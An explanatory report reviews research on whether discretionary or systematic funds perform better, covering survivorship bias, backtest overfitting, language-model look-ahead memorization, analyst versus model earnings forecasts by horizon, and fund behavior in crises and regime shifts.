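Managers have little reason to report a fund's last and worst months. Merging databases recovers some of these months, because a fund that has left one database may still report to another. Joenväärä and colleagues recovered an average of 15.6 such months for 25% of funds, and in those months the funds did about 11 points a year worse than the average fund. Funds that stopped reporting everywhere may have done worse still.

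To account for losses that failed funds never reported, Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2021), in *Hedge Fund Performance*, added a final loss of 50% to the record of every fund that seemed to have failed. The figure is arbitrary, but the adjustment addresses a real gap in the data. Successful funds also stop reporting, often because they have all the money they can manage, and their absence lowers the average. These exits are much rarer than failures. Between 1997 and 2007, about 3% of funds failed each year and 0.7% left after doing well. Between 2008 and 2016, the figures were 5.4% and 0.4%.

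Researchers disagree about whether funds that never report perform worse than those that do. Bollen and colleagues cite one study that found they do, one that found no difference, and one that found that the missing good and bad performers cancel out. They also cite a 2021 study, based on confidential regulatory filings, that found that non-reporting funds performed significantly better. None of these findings separates discretionary from systematic funds.

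### Minimum-record rules

Estimating a fund's alpha takes many months of returns, so researchers often exclude funds with short records. This brings survivorship bias back into data that include dead funds, because a fund that collapses after 20 months, for example, is left out of the study.

Chuang and Kuan required funds to have at least 36 consecutive months of data. If the futures funds' exit rates applied and stayed constant, 52% of discretionary funds and 41% of systematic ones would leave within three years. A 36-month rule would therefore remove a larger share of discretionary funds, many of them failures. Some funds leave for harmless reasons, which weakens the effect, but the rule probably still favors discretionary funds in the comparison.

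Harvey and colleagues avoided the problem in their main results by building monthly indexes from whatever funds were operating at the time, so even a fund with a short record counted while it operated. They applied a 36-month rule only when measuring the spread between individual managers, and warned that it might create survivorship bias.

Arnold and colleagues required 24 months of returns to eliminate backfill, but this doesn't work because a fund can meet the minimum entirely with returns from before it joined the database. The rule also removes funds that died within two years, so it may hide part of the difference in death rates between discretionary and systematic funds.

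### Three verdicts on futures funds

The choice of data can determine whether futures managers (CTAs) seem to have any skill. Bhardwaj, Gorton and Rouwenhorst (2014), in *Fooling Some of the People All of the Time*, found that CTAs earned 6.1% a year above interest before fees from 1994 to 2012. After fees, investors' return above interest was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the funds had no alpha compared with simple, publicly known futures strategies. The paper also showed that some dead funds had been deleted even from the graveyard file, the database's record of dead funds. According to Joenväärä and colleagues, those deleted funds had done worse than the average dead fund. Correcting for this requires old copies of the database, which few researchers have.

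Krohn, Mende and colleagues (2017), in *Performance, Persistence, and Pay*, found the opposite in a large dataset. The CTAs in it earned at least 4.1% a year above interest after fees, and systematic trend followers did significantly better than other kinds. Arnold (2013), in *The Performance Persistence, Flow and Survival of Systematic and Discretionary Commodity Trading*, also found that the average CTA added value after fees and corrections for bias, most clearly among large systematic funds.

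The studies differ in their data, years, corrections and benchmarks, so their disagreement does not isolate the effect of missing funds. It does show that the average return of futures funds is less certain than the standard error in any one study implies. Systematic funds did better in both studies that divided the funds by method.

### Backtests and strategies that fade

A form of survivorship bias also arises when researchers choose the rules for a systematic fund. They backtest many rules, applying each to past prices to see what it would have earned, then keep the best and disregard the others, much as a database omits dead funds.

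Suppose none of the rules has any value. Over five years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A single worthless rule will have a measured ratio of zero on average, but the best of ten independent ones will average about 0.7, the best of 100 about 1.1 and the best of 1,000 about 1.45. With 100 attempts, there is a 90% chance that at least one will be more than two standard errors above zero. AI systems such as AlphaGPT make extra attempts easy, so the number of attempts matters more than it used to.

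Researchers can limit false discoveries by recording every attempt and using a stricter significance threshold as the number of attempts grows. With 100 independent attempts, keeping the chance of any false discovery near 5% requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors instead of two. Researchers can also set aside some data and test the chosen rule on it once. If they then change the rule and test it again on the same data, the second test is no longer independent of the search.

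A rule that did predict returns can also stop working. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published a study of 97 variables that academics had reported as predictors of US share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned on average 26% less after the original study's data ended, and 58% less after publication, than in the original test. At those rates, a rule that earned 5% a year in its original test would earn about 3.7% before publication and 2.1% afterward. The first drop happened before most investors could have read the research, so it gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was overfitting. The further drop after publication suggests that investors traded on the findings and reduced the profit.

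Publication does not explain every decline. Bollen and colleagues tested seven published methods of picking good hedge funds and looked for the month when each one's performance changed most. That month fell in early 2008 for five methods and was May 2011 for the other two, which did not match the publication dates. They think central bank intervention and new regulation were more likely causes.

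If a systematic fund's rule is overfitted or decays, the fund's poor live returns count against systematic funds. Overfitting and decay therefore do not bias a comparison of live funds in favor of systematic ones. Comparing a model's backtest with a manager's actual record can favor the model, because only the manager's record includes disappointing live results.

### Language models that already know the outcome

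Backtests of language models have another fault, because the training data may include the events the models are supposed to predict. A model trained on text up to 2024 has probably been trained on accounts of how markets behaved after March 2020. If it is tested on a headline from that month, its trades may reflect that information, and the backtest will overstate its forecasting skill.

In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu showed, in *The Memorization Problem*, that language models could recall exact values of economic variables from before their training data ended, but not from after. Telling a model to ignore later information did not prevent this recall. Removing names did not reliably help either, because the models could often identify the company from the remaining details.

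The damage from training a model on later text depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He and colleagues trained a series of models using only text available at each date. When these models predicted the next day's share returns from news, the Sharpe ratio was similar to that of larger models that had seen later text. He and colleagues concluded that memory had added little in this case. Chuang and Kuan had even less reason to worry because, although their model's training text ran to 2019, after their sample ended, they used it only to classify fund descriptions.

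The safest test uses only events after the training data end, preferably with forecasts recorded before the outcomes are known, but this leaves a short record. One year of results is enough to rule out luck only if the appraisal ratio is at least 2. A ratio of 0.5 requires 16 years, and developers would replace most models long before then. Models trained on dated text allow a longer test, but they must be built for the purpose and have less text to learn from.

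### Which studies corrected for what

The table shows the two main hedge fund comparisons alongside Arnold and colleagues' survival study and a study by Bollen and colleagues that did not separate discretionary from systematic funds. All four kept dead funds in the data.

| Study | Databases | Backfill | Minimum record | Final losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | 1 | Removed by listing date | None for main results | Not added |
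| Chuang and Kuan | 1 | First 12 months removed | 36 months | Not added |
| Arnold and colleagues | 1 | Not removed | 24 months | Not added |
| Bollen and colleagues | 6 | First 12 months removed | 24 months | 50% loss added |

Of the studies that compare discretionary and systematic funds, Harvey and colleagues' study made the best corrections, but it left out the losses that funds suffer after their last report. This probably favors discretionary funds, because among futures funds with at least $10 million, their annual failure rate was 1.8 percentage points higher than that of systematic funds. If each failure hid a loss of 50%, the omission would raise discretionary funds' average return by 0.9 points a year relative to systematic funds. If the hidden loss were about 14%, as the months recovered by Joenväärä and colleagues imply, the effect would be about 0.3 points.

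Correcting for this would probably widen systematic macro funds' lead a little. If equity funds fail in the same pattern, it would also turn discretionary equity funds' 0.11-point lead into a small lead for systematic funds. Both changes would be within the studies' margin of error. The direction of the distortion is less clear in Chuang and Kuan's study, because the 36-month rule probably favors discretionary funds while the remaining backfill may favor systematic macro funds.

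## At which time horizons do people forecast better than models?

Analysts have usually forecast company earnings better than statistical models when the results were due within about a year, and worse when they were two or three years away. A model that starts from the analysts' forecast and corrects it has done better than either alone. In investing, by contrast, computers dominate trading over seconds and minutes, while stock funds that hold shares for years have done better than funds that trade quickly. There is less evidence on these long-term funds, because long holding periods produce few independent outcomes, and it does not separate discretionary funds from systematic ones.

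### Forecast horizon and holding period

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. It can be much shorter or longer than the holding period, which is how long an investor keeps a position. A manager who has owned a share for ten years may have decided each quarter to keep it by looking only at the next set of results. A fund that trades every day may be reacting to changes in forecasts of earnings two years away. Good returns at funds that hold shares for years therefore do not prove that their managers forecast well over long horizons.

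Companies report earnings on a schedule, so researchers can score tens of thousands of dated earnings forecasts. The forecasters are mostly analysts at banks and brokers, who publish estimates for clients and do not run funds. Studies of holding periods cover fund managers themselves, but researchers have to infer the managers' skill from returns.

### Company earnings one to three years ahead

The most detailed comparison by horizon is de Silva and Thesmar's *Noise in Expectations* (2021), which studied US companies outside finance that announced annual earnings between 1990 and 2020. For each company and year, they took the median analyst forecast issued within 45 days of the latest annual results. They trained seven machine learning methods on the previous five years of accounting and share-price data to forecast the same earnings. Unlike the models, the analysts could also use information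 outside these data.

The table gives the average squared error as a percentage of average squared earnings, so a perfect forecaster would score 0%.

| Forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 11.0% | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| Assume earnings stay the same | 20.1% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| Best model | 15.6% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Best model that also uses the analysts' forecast | 9.7% | 24.2% | 24.3% |

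One year ahead, the analysts beat all seven methods, with an error 29% lower than the best method's. Two years ahead, all seven methods beat the analysts, and so did assuming that earnings would not change. Three years ahead, the best model's error was 41% lower than the analysts'. Far fewer companies have three-year forecasts, and those that do tend to be larger, older and more profitable.

Adding the analysts' forecasts to the data still cut the best model's error at longer horizons, by 8% at two years and 3% at three.

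### Information, bias and noise

De Silva and Thesmar split the gap between analysts and models into three parts:

analysts' error − model's error = bias + noise − information advantage

Bias is the part of the analysts' error that public data could have predicted, such as a habit of overrating fast-growing companies. Noise is the random scatter that makes two analysts with the same facts give different answers. The information advantage is the useful knowledge that the analysts had and the databases lacked, including soft information, which is hard to put into numbers.

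Suppose public data imply that a company will earn $2.00 a share, and analysts looking at such data usually forecast $2.20. The extra 20 cents is bias. If the analysts forecast $2.50 for this company, the other 30 cents is either information or noise. Researchers can't tell which from one company, but across thousands they can measure how much of these extra amounts later shows up in earnings. That part is information, and the rest is noise.

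These are de Silva and Thesmar's estimates, averaged over the seven methods. They scaled earnings by share price here, so the totals differ somewhat from the gaps in the first table.

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.39% | 11.36% | 12.59% |
| Noise | 1.58% | 5.19% | 8.65% |
| Information advantage | 5.68% | 4.63% | 5.62% |
| Analysts' error minus model's error | −1.71% | 11.92% | 15.62% |

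On these figures, analysts lose their lead over models at longer horizons because their bias and noise grow while their information advantage hardly changes. When analysts depart by a dollar from what they would normally forecast given the public data, the expected change in earnings is information / (information + noise), or about 78 cents at one year, 47 cents at two and 39 cents at three. Users of forecasts two or three years ahead should therefore discount such departures by more than half.

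In the published version of the paper, De Silva and Thesmar (2024) instead report that the information advantage "decays rapidly" with horizon, so the discount at two and three years should probably be larger still. The estimate also depends on the assumption that analysts weigh their private information correctly. When they relaxed this assumption in the 2021 version, they found that analysts gave private information too much weight at long horizons. Some of the measured advantage may also come from public information that the databases left out, which a model that reads news and company documents could now use.

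Averaging many forecasts reduces noise as long as the forecasters' errors are independent. De Silva and Thesmar estimated that going from one analyst to an unlimited number would cut noise from 1.8% to 0.4% at one year and from 6.5% to 3.2% at three years. About half of the three-year noise is therefore common to all the analysts, so averaging can't remove it. Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares, but a model can estimate that bias from past errors and subtract it.

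Outside the stock market, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) estimated that noise makes up 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' squared error, about as much as bias does.

De Silva and Thesmar propose that forecasts get noisier at longer horizons because people fall back on a rough default when an outcome is hard to predict. This default is based on current earnings and varies from person to person. A forecaster who knew how earnings behave would instead move toward the long-run average for more distant dates, and forecasts near the same average contain little noise. Consistent with this account, analysts disagree more about distant years, and their forecasts are noisier for companies with volatile earnings.

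### How optimism grows with the horizon

Much of analysts' bias is optimism. *Man versus Machine Learning* (Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) compared about a million analyst forecasts at each horizon with reported earnings from 1986 to 2019.

| Forecast | Average earnings per share | Average overestimate | Overestimate as share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | $0.291 | $0.028 | 10% |
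| Two quarters ahead | $0.323 | $0.053 | 16% |
| Three quarters ahead | $0.341 | $0.072 | 21% |
| One year ahead | $1.167 | $0.154 | 13% |
| Two years ahead | $1.387 | $0.384 | 28% |

The percentage falls from the three-quarter horizon to the one-year horizon because the first forecasts are of quarterly earnings and the second are of annual earnings. Analysts update an annual forecast every month, and by the later months the company has already reported part of the year. Within each type, analysts are more optimistic the further ahead they forecast. *Experts' earning forecasts*, an older study, also found that analysts' average bias shrank from about 60% a year before the announcement to 10% a month before. In that study the analysts did no better a year ahead than a forecast of unchanged earnings, so the horizon at which people lose their lead has varied between datasets.

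Analysts' optimism may come from incentives as well as poor judgment. An analyst who needs access to a company's managers has a reason to make favorable forecasts, and nobody will check a two-year forecast soon. Fund managers lose money when they are too optimistic, so they may be less biased than these analysts.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also built a random forest model, which averages the predictions of thousands of simple decision trees. Its average squared error was 2% to 8% lower than the analysts' at every horizon, including one quarter. This is consistent with the analysts' win at one year in de Silva and Thesmar's test, because the analysts' own forecasts were among the random forest's most important inputs, so it was correcting their forecasts.

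Van Binsbergen and colleagues also tested a strategy of buying the shares that analysts underrated most and betting against those they overrated most, which earned an alpha of 1.54% a month. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) traced that profit to look-ahead bias, the use of information not yet available on the forecast date. Without this bias, the alpha disappeared and simple linear models forecast as accurately as the machine-learning model. The model's small lead in accuracy is therefore also doubtful. The finding that analysts' optimism grows with horizon is more reliable, because it depends only on their forecasts and the reported earnings.

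### What newer models have changed

Recent studies leave the short-horizon result in place but make it look less like a contest between people and machines.

Whether a model beats analysts depends heavily on how it is set up, so a researcher who tries only a few set-ups could easily report a win for either side. In *Expectations Matter* (2026), John Campbell, Zhongjin Lu and two co-authors tested 3,024 ways of setting up a machine learning forecast, and about 80% failed to beat the analysts. Lu says in Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* that a model does worse than a person unless it receives the analyst's forecast and corrects it. The best set-ups gained most on small companies, where an analyst may have no colleagues covering the same firm to compare notes with. The lead of these set-ups over analysts has narrowed in recent years.

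*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) found that models had a 7% lower squared error than analysts over 1986 to 2019, but that analysts did better after 2013. Frank and colleagues think analysts had started using the same methods, which became easy to run once scikit-learn, a free software library, reached a stable version in 2012. To check, they looked up analysts' education and found that, after 2013, the 173 with degrees in subjects such as statistics and computer science changed how they revised their forecasts much more than the other 685 did. Recent analyst forecasts may therefore be partly based on models.

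Frank and colleagues also question whether only humans are biased. They used a standard test of whether forecasts tend to be too high after forecasters raise them (overreaction) or still too low (underreaction). One year ahead, the analysts underreacted and the models passed. Two years ahead, the analysts roughly passed and the models overreacted strongly.

Models have no emotions, so the explanation must be statistical. Suppose a company's true earning power keeps 80% of any change from one year to the next, and reported figures contain random error with half the variance of earning power. By Frank and colleagues' formula, a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the latest figure but ignores older ones will on average be 27 cents too high after raising a forecast by $1. The latest figure has moved partly because of random error, which will not recur. An analyst who overreacts in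 this way may be reasoning sensibly from noisy data.

Evidence from outside the United States also favors people at short horizons. Yuhan Ye compared analysts and models in 47 stock markets from 1985 to 2024 and found that analysts were still ahead, though their lead had narrowed because the models improved faster. The result is similar for language models that forecast earnings from company filings. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), the strongest models beat the median analyst only 40% to 43% of the time and the best analyst 22% to 25% of the time. On average, their forecasts fell close to the middle of the analysts' range.

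### Skill and the number of bets

A fund's results depend on how often it can use its forecasts as well as on how good they are. Richard Grinold set out the relationship in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = forecast skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is another name for the appraisal ratio. Forecast skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect foresight. For up-or-down calls, a skill of 0.05 means being right 52.5% of the time, and 0.15 means 57.5%.

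A model with a skill of 0.05 that makes 400 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.05 × √400 = 1.0. A manager with three times the skill who makes 40 bets has a ratio of 0.15 × √40 ≈ 0.95. The model does slightly better, although each of its forecasts is much worse. Computers are therefore suited to using small advantages many times, while a person who can study only a few companies has to know a lot about each.

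The word "independent" matters, however. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, the model's 400 bets are worth about 19 and its ratio falls to 0.22. The manager's 40 bets are worth about 14, which gives a ratio of 0.55. A systematic fund with hundreds of positions may therefore be making far fewer separate bets than it appears to.

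Holding positions for longer also reduces the number of bets. If the manager keeps each of the 40 shares for five years, they make only eight new decisions a year. If these are independent, the ratio drops to 0.15 × √8 ≈ 0.42. Getting back to 0.95 would take a skill of 0.34, or being right 67% of the time. The formula ignores trading costs, which are highest for funds that trade often, so the real disadvantage of holding longer is smaller.

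### Trading within seconds and days

At the shortest holding periods, computers have an advantage in speed that does not depend on judgment. A large buy order pushes up the price, so an execution algorithm splits it into small pieces and spreads them over minutes or hours, adjusting each piece to the orders then on the exchange. Those orders can change thousands of times a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal. People still set the limits for these algorithms and negotiate trades that are too large or too unusual for the exchange.

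Fast trading is also easier to evaluate. A trading desk can randomly assign similar orders to two algorithms, compare the prices they get, and have thousands of results within weeks. This kind of experiment is not possible with five-year investments.

The advantage of computers at short holding periods belongs to systems built and tested for them, and speed alone is not enough. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast near-term returns from past returns. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent moves, but the models expected the moves to continue, as people often do. Their forecasts were also too optimistic and too confident, and better prompts did not fully fix this.

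### Funds that hold shares for years

Lan, Moneta and Wermers (2024), in *Holding Horizon*, measured how long US stock mutual funds keep their stocks. They averaged the time since a fund first bought each stock, weighted by the stock's share of the portfolio. A fund with 60% of its money in a stock bought six years ago and 40% in one bought a year ago has a holding horizon of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 years.

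Earlier studies often estimated holding periods from turnover, the fraction of a portfolio that a fund replaces each year. If a fund keeps 60% of its portfolio in stocks that it replaces after six years and 40% in stocks that it replaces after one, it replaces 0.6/6 + 0.4/1 = 50% of its portfolio a year. That suggests a holding period of two years, although the average weighted by position size is four. Turnover therefore understates how long funds with a mixture of old and new positions hold their stocks.

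Lan and colleagues compared each fund with others of the same style. The fifth of funds with the shortest horizons held shares for 1.1 years on average, and the fifth with the longest held them for 4.8 years. Over the next five years, the tenth with the longest horizons earned 7% to 9% more than their risks explained, or roughly 1.5% a year. That was 5 to 12 percentage points more than the tenth with the shortest horizons earned. The shares that long-horizon funds favored beat those that short-horizon funds favored by 3.6 points a year.

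The patient funds differed from their benchmarks about as much as the impatient funds did, so they were not just copying an index. The link between patience and performance disappeared among funds that stayed close to an index.

Lan and colleagues did not separate discretionary funds from systematic ones. Most US stock funds are discretionary, so the patient group probably consists mainly of funds where people choose the stocks. If so, the study shows that patient people did better than impatient people, but not whether a patient model would have done as well.

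The risk adjustment may also be incomplete. The study's main benchmarks cover the market, company size, value and recent winners, but not profitability. Patient funds tend to own companies with strong finances, and investors can now cheaply buy a factor based on such companies. As with Warren Buffett's record, a simple rule may later explain some of the apparent skill.

### Is long-horizon skill real or only hard to refute?

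Thirty years of data contain only six five-year periods that don't overlap. Starting a new period every quarter gives 101, but neighboring periods share 19 of their 20 quarters. Statistical corrections can allow for the overlap, but they don't add independent periods. Having hundreds of funds helps less than it seems to, because patient managers often own similar companies and do well or badly together. A few unusually good stretches for stable, profitable companies could therefore account for much of the result.

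If patient managers understand companies' prospects, the companies they hold should keep reporting better results than others expected. Lan and colleagues found that these companies later had better news about their cash flows, that analysts raised their earnings forecasts, and that the shares rose more around earnings announcements. Such news comes every quarter, so it provides many more outcomes than five-year returns do. It is the strongest reason to think that patient funds, as a group, have some skill.

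This is harder to reconcile with the analysts' poor record at two and three years. Fund managers may forecast better than analysts because they choose a few companies they understand, whereas analysts must publish a forecast for every company they cover. Or patient managers may not forecast far ahead at all. They may buy a sound company, check each quarter that it is still sound, and save on trading costs by keeping the shares. That would be a series of short-horizon judgments, at which people do well.

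An individual manager's long-horizon skill is still almost impossible to test. It takes about 178 independent decisions to show that a manager who is right 57.5% of the time is not guessing. That would take four and a half years at 40 decisions a year, but 22 years at eight a year, by which time the manager may have retired. Recording a forecast of the next quarter's results for each of the 40 shares would produce 160 outcomes a year. These would show early on whether the manager's reasons for holding the shares were proving right, though they would not test the five-year forecast directly.

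## Do people do better than models when markets change abruptly?

Discretionary US stock funds did better than systematic ones in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, but people have no general talent for handling crises. Most actively managed stock funds lagged the market in early 2020, and systematic trend-following funds have made some of their best returns in long crises. People have the clearest advantage in noticing changes with a visible cause, such as a new accounting rule. Only some managers have forecast well after a change, and cutting risk has helped on some days and hurt on others.

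### Why people might have the advantage

A model estimates from past data how one thing predicts another, such as how much more cheap shares earn than expensive ones. After a regime shift, which is a lasting or abrupt change in how markets behave, the model keeps applying the old estimate. A person can read about the cause of the change and reason about a situation that has never occurred. O'Reilly's *Racing with the Machine* similarly argues that systematic stock strategies do best when volatility is low to moderate and the future resembles the past.

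*The Effect of New Accounting Standards on the Performance of Quantitative Investors* (Dyer, Guest and Yu, 2021) gives two examples of funds hurt by changes in markets. In 2001, US stock markets began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which helped high-frequency traders and hurt funds that profited from small price gaps between similar shares. In 2008, funds lost money if they had expected the 2003–2007 pattern in the returns of cheap and expensive shares to continue.

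A model can adapt to an abrupt market change, but slowly. Suppose it gives equal weight to the last ten years of monthly data. A year after the change, only 12 of its 120 months come from the new regime, so its estimate has moved about a tenth of the way to the new value. If its designers shorten the window to two years, the estimate moves halfway in a year, but it is also noisier, with a standard error √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large, because the model uses a fifth of the data.

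People also learn from the past, but they have few crises to draw on. The United States has had six recessions since 1980, so a manager with a 30-year career has seen three or four. Living through one early may help. In *Recession managers and mutual fund performance*, Chen, Lasfer and colleagues found that managers who began their careers in recessions later timed the market better than others.

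When markets shift abruptly, a fund has to notice that the regime has changed, forecast how markets will behave in the new one, and decide how far to cut risk in the meantime. Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at the others. A manager may see a crash coming and sell, for example, but then fail to forecast the recovery.

### Stock picking in booms and market timing in recessions

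In *Man vs. Machine: Quantitative and Discretionary Equity Management*, Simona Abis developed a theory of how systematic funds, which she calls "quantitative", differ from discretionary ones. Discretionary managers can study only a limited amount of information but can choose what to study as conditions change. Systematic funds process far more information but follow fixed rules. The theory therefore predicts that systematic funds will pick stocks in all conditions, while discretionary managers will switch to judging the direction of the whole market when that matters more. It also predicts that systematic funds will crowd into the same trades because they learn from similar signals.

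According to Chuang and Kuan, Abis tested this by collecting the strategy descriptions of 2,607 US mutual funds, sorting 200 by hand as systematic or discretionary, and training an algorithm to sort the rest. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, reports that from 2000 to 2017 systematic funds did better outside recessions and discretionary funds did better during them. This is the most direct evidence that people do better in bad times. But the period included only two recessions, which lasted 26 of the 216 months, and the second was an unusually severe financial crisis.

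Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2014), in *Time-Varying Fund Manager Skill*, found that managers shifted from picking stocks well in booms to timing the market well in recessions. Their explanation is that a recession affects most companies at once and makes investors demand higher returns for bearing risk, so studying the economy becomes more useful than studying individual firms.

Researchers can separate the two skills by looking at what a fund holds. For each share, let w be its weight in the fund, m its weight in the market, β its sensitivity to the market, r its next return and R the market's next return. Adding up over all shares gives:

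timing = sum of (w − m) × βR

picking = sum of (w − m) × (r − βR)

In a hypothetical market with two equally large companies, a manager who expects a fall puts 70% of the fund in the steadier one. The market then drops 10%.

| Share | Weight in market | Weight in fund | Beta | Return | Part due to market | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50% | 70% | 0.5 | −4% | −5% | +1% |
| Volatile | 50% | 30% | 1.5 | −16% | −15% | −1% |

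Timing contributed 0.2 × (−5%) + (−0.2) × (−15%) = 2 points, and picking contributed 0.2 × 1% + (−0.2) × (−1%) = 0.4 points. The fund lost 7.6%, 2.4 points less than the market.

Kacperczyk and colleagues also found that the same managers picked stocks well in booms and timed the market well in recessions, and that these managers beat both other funds and passive benchmarks. This is evidence that some managers can forecast well in a new regime, but not that the typical manager can. The study did not compare discretionary funds with systematic ones.

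Managers, like models, may assume that old patterns will hold. Guarino, Wang and Yu, in *Extrapolation and Rational Inattention*, analyzed Chinese fund managers' twice-yearly reports and found that the managers expected past market returns to continue. This hurt their market timing but accompanied better stock picking, and the two effects canceled out. The managers extrapolated most during economic expansions, so the habit may be strongest just before a downturn.

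Discretionary managers seem to do better in volatile markets even outside recessions. Alpha Architect's *The Impact of Market Conditions on Active Equity Management* summarizes Harsh Parikh, Karen McQuiston and Sujian Zhi's comparison of US managers from 1996 to 2016. Discretionary managers beat their benchmarks by much more when volatility was high and when the returns of individual shares differed widely. In calm markets they added little or nothing. Systematic managers' results varied less with either condition, and were best when shares did not all move together. Returns are before fees, and the managers reported them themselves, so the worst performers may be missing.

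### Crises in which people did no better

*Mutual Fund Performance and Flows During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Pastor and Vorsatz, 2020) found that most active US stock funds did worse than passive benchmarks from February 20 to April 30, 2020, which is evidence against the popular belief that active managers earn their fees in bad times. According to Wealth Professional's *Analysis of performance and flows offers evidence against popular hypothesis*, 74.2% of funds lagged the S&P 500, 57.6% lagged a FTSE/Russell index suited to their style, and 54.2% lagged the benchmark named in their own prospectus.

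The S&P 500 is a harsh comparison because many funds hold smaller or cheaper companies, which fell further. Slightly more than half of the funds trailed their own benchmarks, roughly what one would expect from managers with no special skill in a crisis.

The fast rebound made the period especially hard for people who sold. The S&P 500 lost about a third of its value between February 19 and March 23, then regained more than half of the loss by April 30. A manager who recognized the danger and sold at the close on March 12, after a one-day fall of 9.5%, would have missed a 17% rise by the end of April.

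Evidence from other countries is also unfavorable. *Do Mutual Funds Outperform During Recessions?* (Fink, Raatz and Weigert, 2015) tested earlier US findings that mutual funds do better in downturns. Across 16 countries, funds underperformed by a statistically significant 0.4% in downturn months. US funds also underperformed in downturns from 1980 to 2010. This is compatible with Kacperczyk and colleagues' result, since a minority of skilled managers can time the market well while the average fund does badly.

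Both of these studies compare funds with benchmarks, but a discretionary fund can lag its benchmark and still beat a systematic fund. This seems to have happened among equity market-neutral hedge funds. A research note published by CAIA, an association for professionals in alternative investments, found that systematic funds of this kind trailed discretionary ones from 2018 and did especially badly in the Covid crisis. But faster adaptation is probably not why the discretionary managers did better, according to the note.

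In the previous financial crisis, systematic hedge funds gained 3.29% from January 2007 to March 2009 while discretionary funds lost 4.77%, according to CXO Advisory's summary of a study that appears to be Chincarini's 2009 draft. Discretionary funds gained more in rising markets (25% against 15%) but lost more in falling ones (16% against 2%). Much of this gap comes from the systematic group's equity market-neutral funds, which are always hedged against the market and so don't rely on anyone noticing a change.

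Trend-following funds are the clearest evidence that models can work even when markets stop behaving as they did in the past. Société Générale's index of such funds gained about 21% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%, and about 27% in 2022, when the S&P 500 lost 18%. These funds can profit in a new regime unlike the old one, as long as prices that start moving keep going in the same direction for months.

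Trend following can profit from a long decline but lose money in a sudden crash and rebound, as a simple rule shows. At the end of each month, the rule buys the S&P 500 if it is above its level of a year earlier, and bets against it otherwise. It would have turned against the market at the end of January 2008, before most of that crisis's fall. In 2020 it would have stayed invested through the Covid crash, turned against the market at the end of March, and then lost money as the index rose 13% in April. Actual trend funds trade dozens of markets and measure trends over several time periods, which reduces the losses from such mistakes. The headline of a Risk.net report, *‘Trend’ triumphs in uncertainty, but not as it wanes*, describes the same weakness.

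### Noticing that the past no longer applies

A fund's own returns are a poor guide to whether the market regime has changed, because showing that a strategy has stopped working takes as many years of returns as showing that it worked. For a strategy that had a Sharpe ratio of 1, that is about four years. To notice sooner, people need information other than the returns.

Accounting rules provide such information because regulators publish new ones before they take effect. Dyer and colleagues studied three US rule changes that altered companies' balance sheets, covering pensions (2006), outside shareholders' stakes in subsidiaries (2008) and leases (2018). They started with 74 proposed standards, took the ten that drew the most public comments and kept those that directly affected balance sheets.

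Suppose an airline has $10 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, a ratio of 2. It also has $4 billion of lease obligations, which it has always disclosed in footnotes. When a new rule moves the leases onto the balance sheet as debt, the ratio jumps to 2.8, though nothing about the business has changed. An analyst who follows the company will know why, but a model that treats rising debt as a warning may sell the shares.

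In the year after each new accounting standard, systematic mutual funds trailed discretionary ones by an annualized 3.3 percentage points. The average fund in the sample earned about 11% a year. Most of the shortfall came in the first six months, and it had disappeared by the second year. It was concentrated in funds that favored cheap shares, whose models rely heavily on balance sheets. Funds that relied on past prices or company size showed no such effect.

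The systematic funds did not abandon their strategies, but they traded more, which probably added to their costs. Funds whose descriptions suggested that they mixed models with human judgment suffered less, and so did systematic funds that charged higher fees, which Dyer and colleagues treat as a sign of more human involvement. This is the best evidence that people help by noticing a regime shift, because it compares similar funds that differ in how much human input they use.

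The size of the effect is uncertain because other market events overlapped with the rule changes. The year after the pension rule included August 2007, when many systematic stock funds had sudden losses. The year after the 2008 rule included the financial crisis and its aftermath, and the lease rule came during a slump in systematic investing. Strategies that buy cheap shares did badly in some of these episodes for reasons unrelated to accounting, so comparing these strategies with price-based ones may not fully separate the causes.

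The slump of 2018–2020 was much harder to diagnose. Shares in expensive, fast-growing companies kept beating shares in cheap ones, which many systematic funds owned. Investors asked whether technology and low interest rates had permanently ended the old pattern of cheap shares doing better. The losses were not enough evidence to tell, since even a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 19% chance of earning less than the interest rate over three years. Losses at hundreds of funds added little evidence, because many of the funds held similar positions.

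AQR's founder, Cliff Asness, disagreed with those who thought the pattern had broken, and in November 2019 he argued for a modest extra tilt toward cheap shares. Cheap shares fell further behind for most of 2020, then recovered strongly over the next two years. A manager who dropped the strategy in mid-2020, believing the regime had changed, would have missed the recovery.

Some systematic managers try to identify regimes with models. AIMA's *The quant renaissance* sorts the economy since 1994 into regimes, drawing on work by Man Numeric, a systematic unit of Man Group. In this scheme, systematic stock strategies do best during steady growth in the middle of an expansion. Their slumps tend to follow the overheated end of an expansion, when nearly everything rises together. These regimes fit history well partly because their designers already know which periods went badly.

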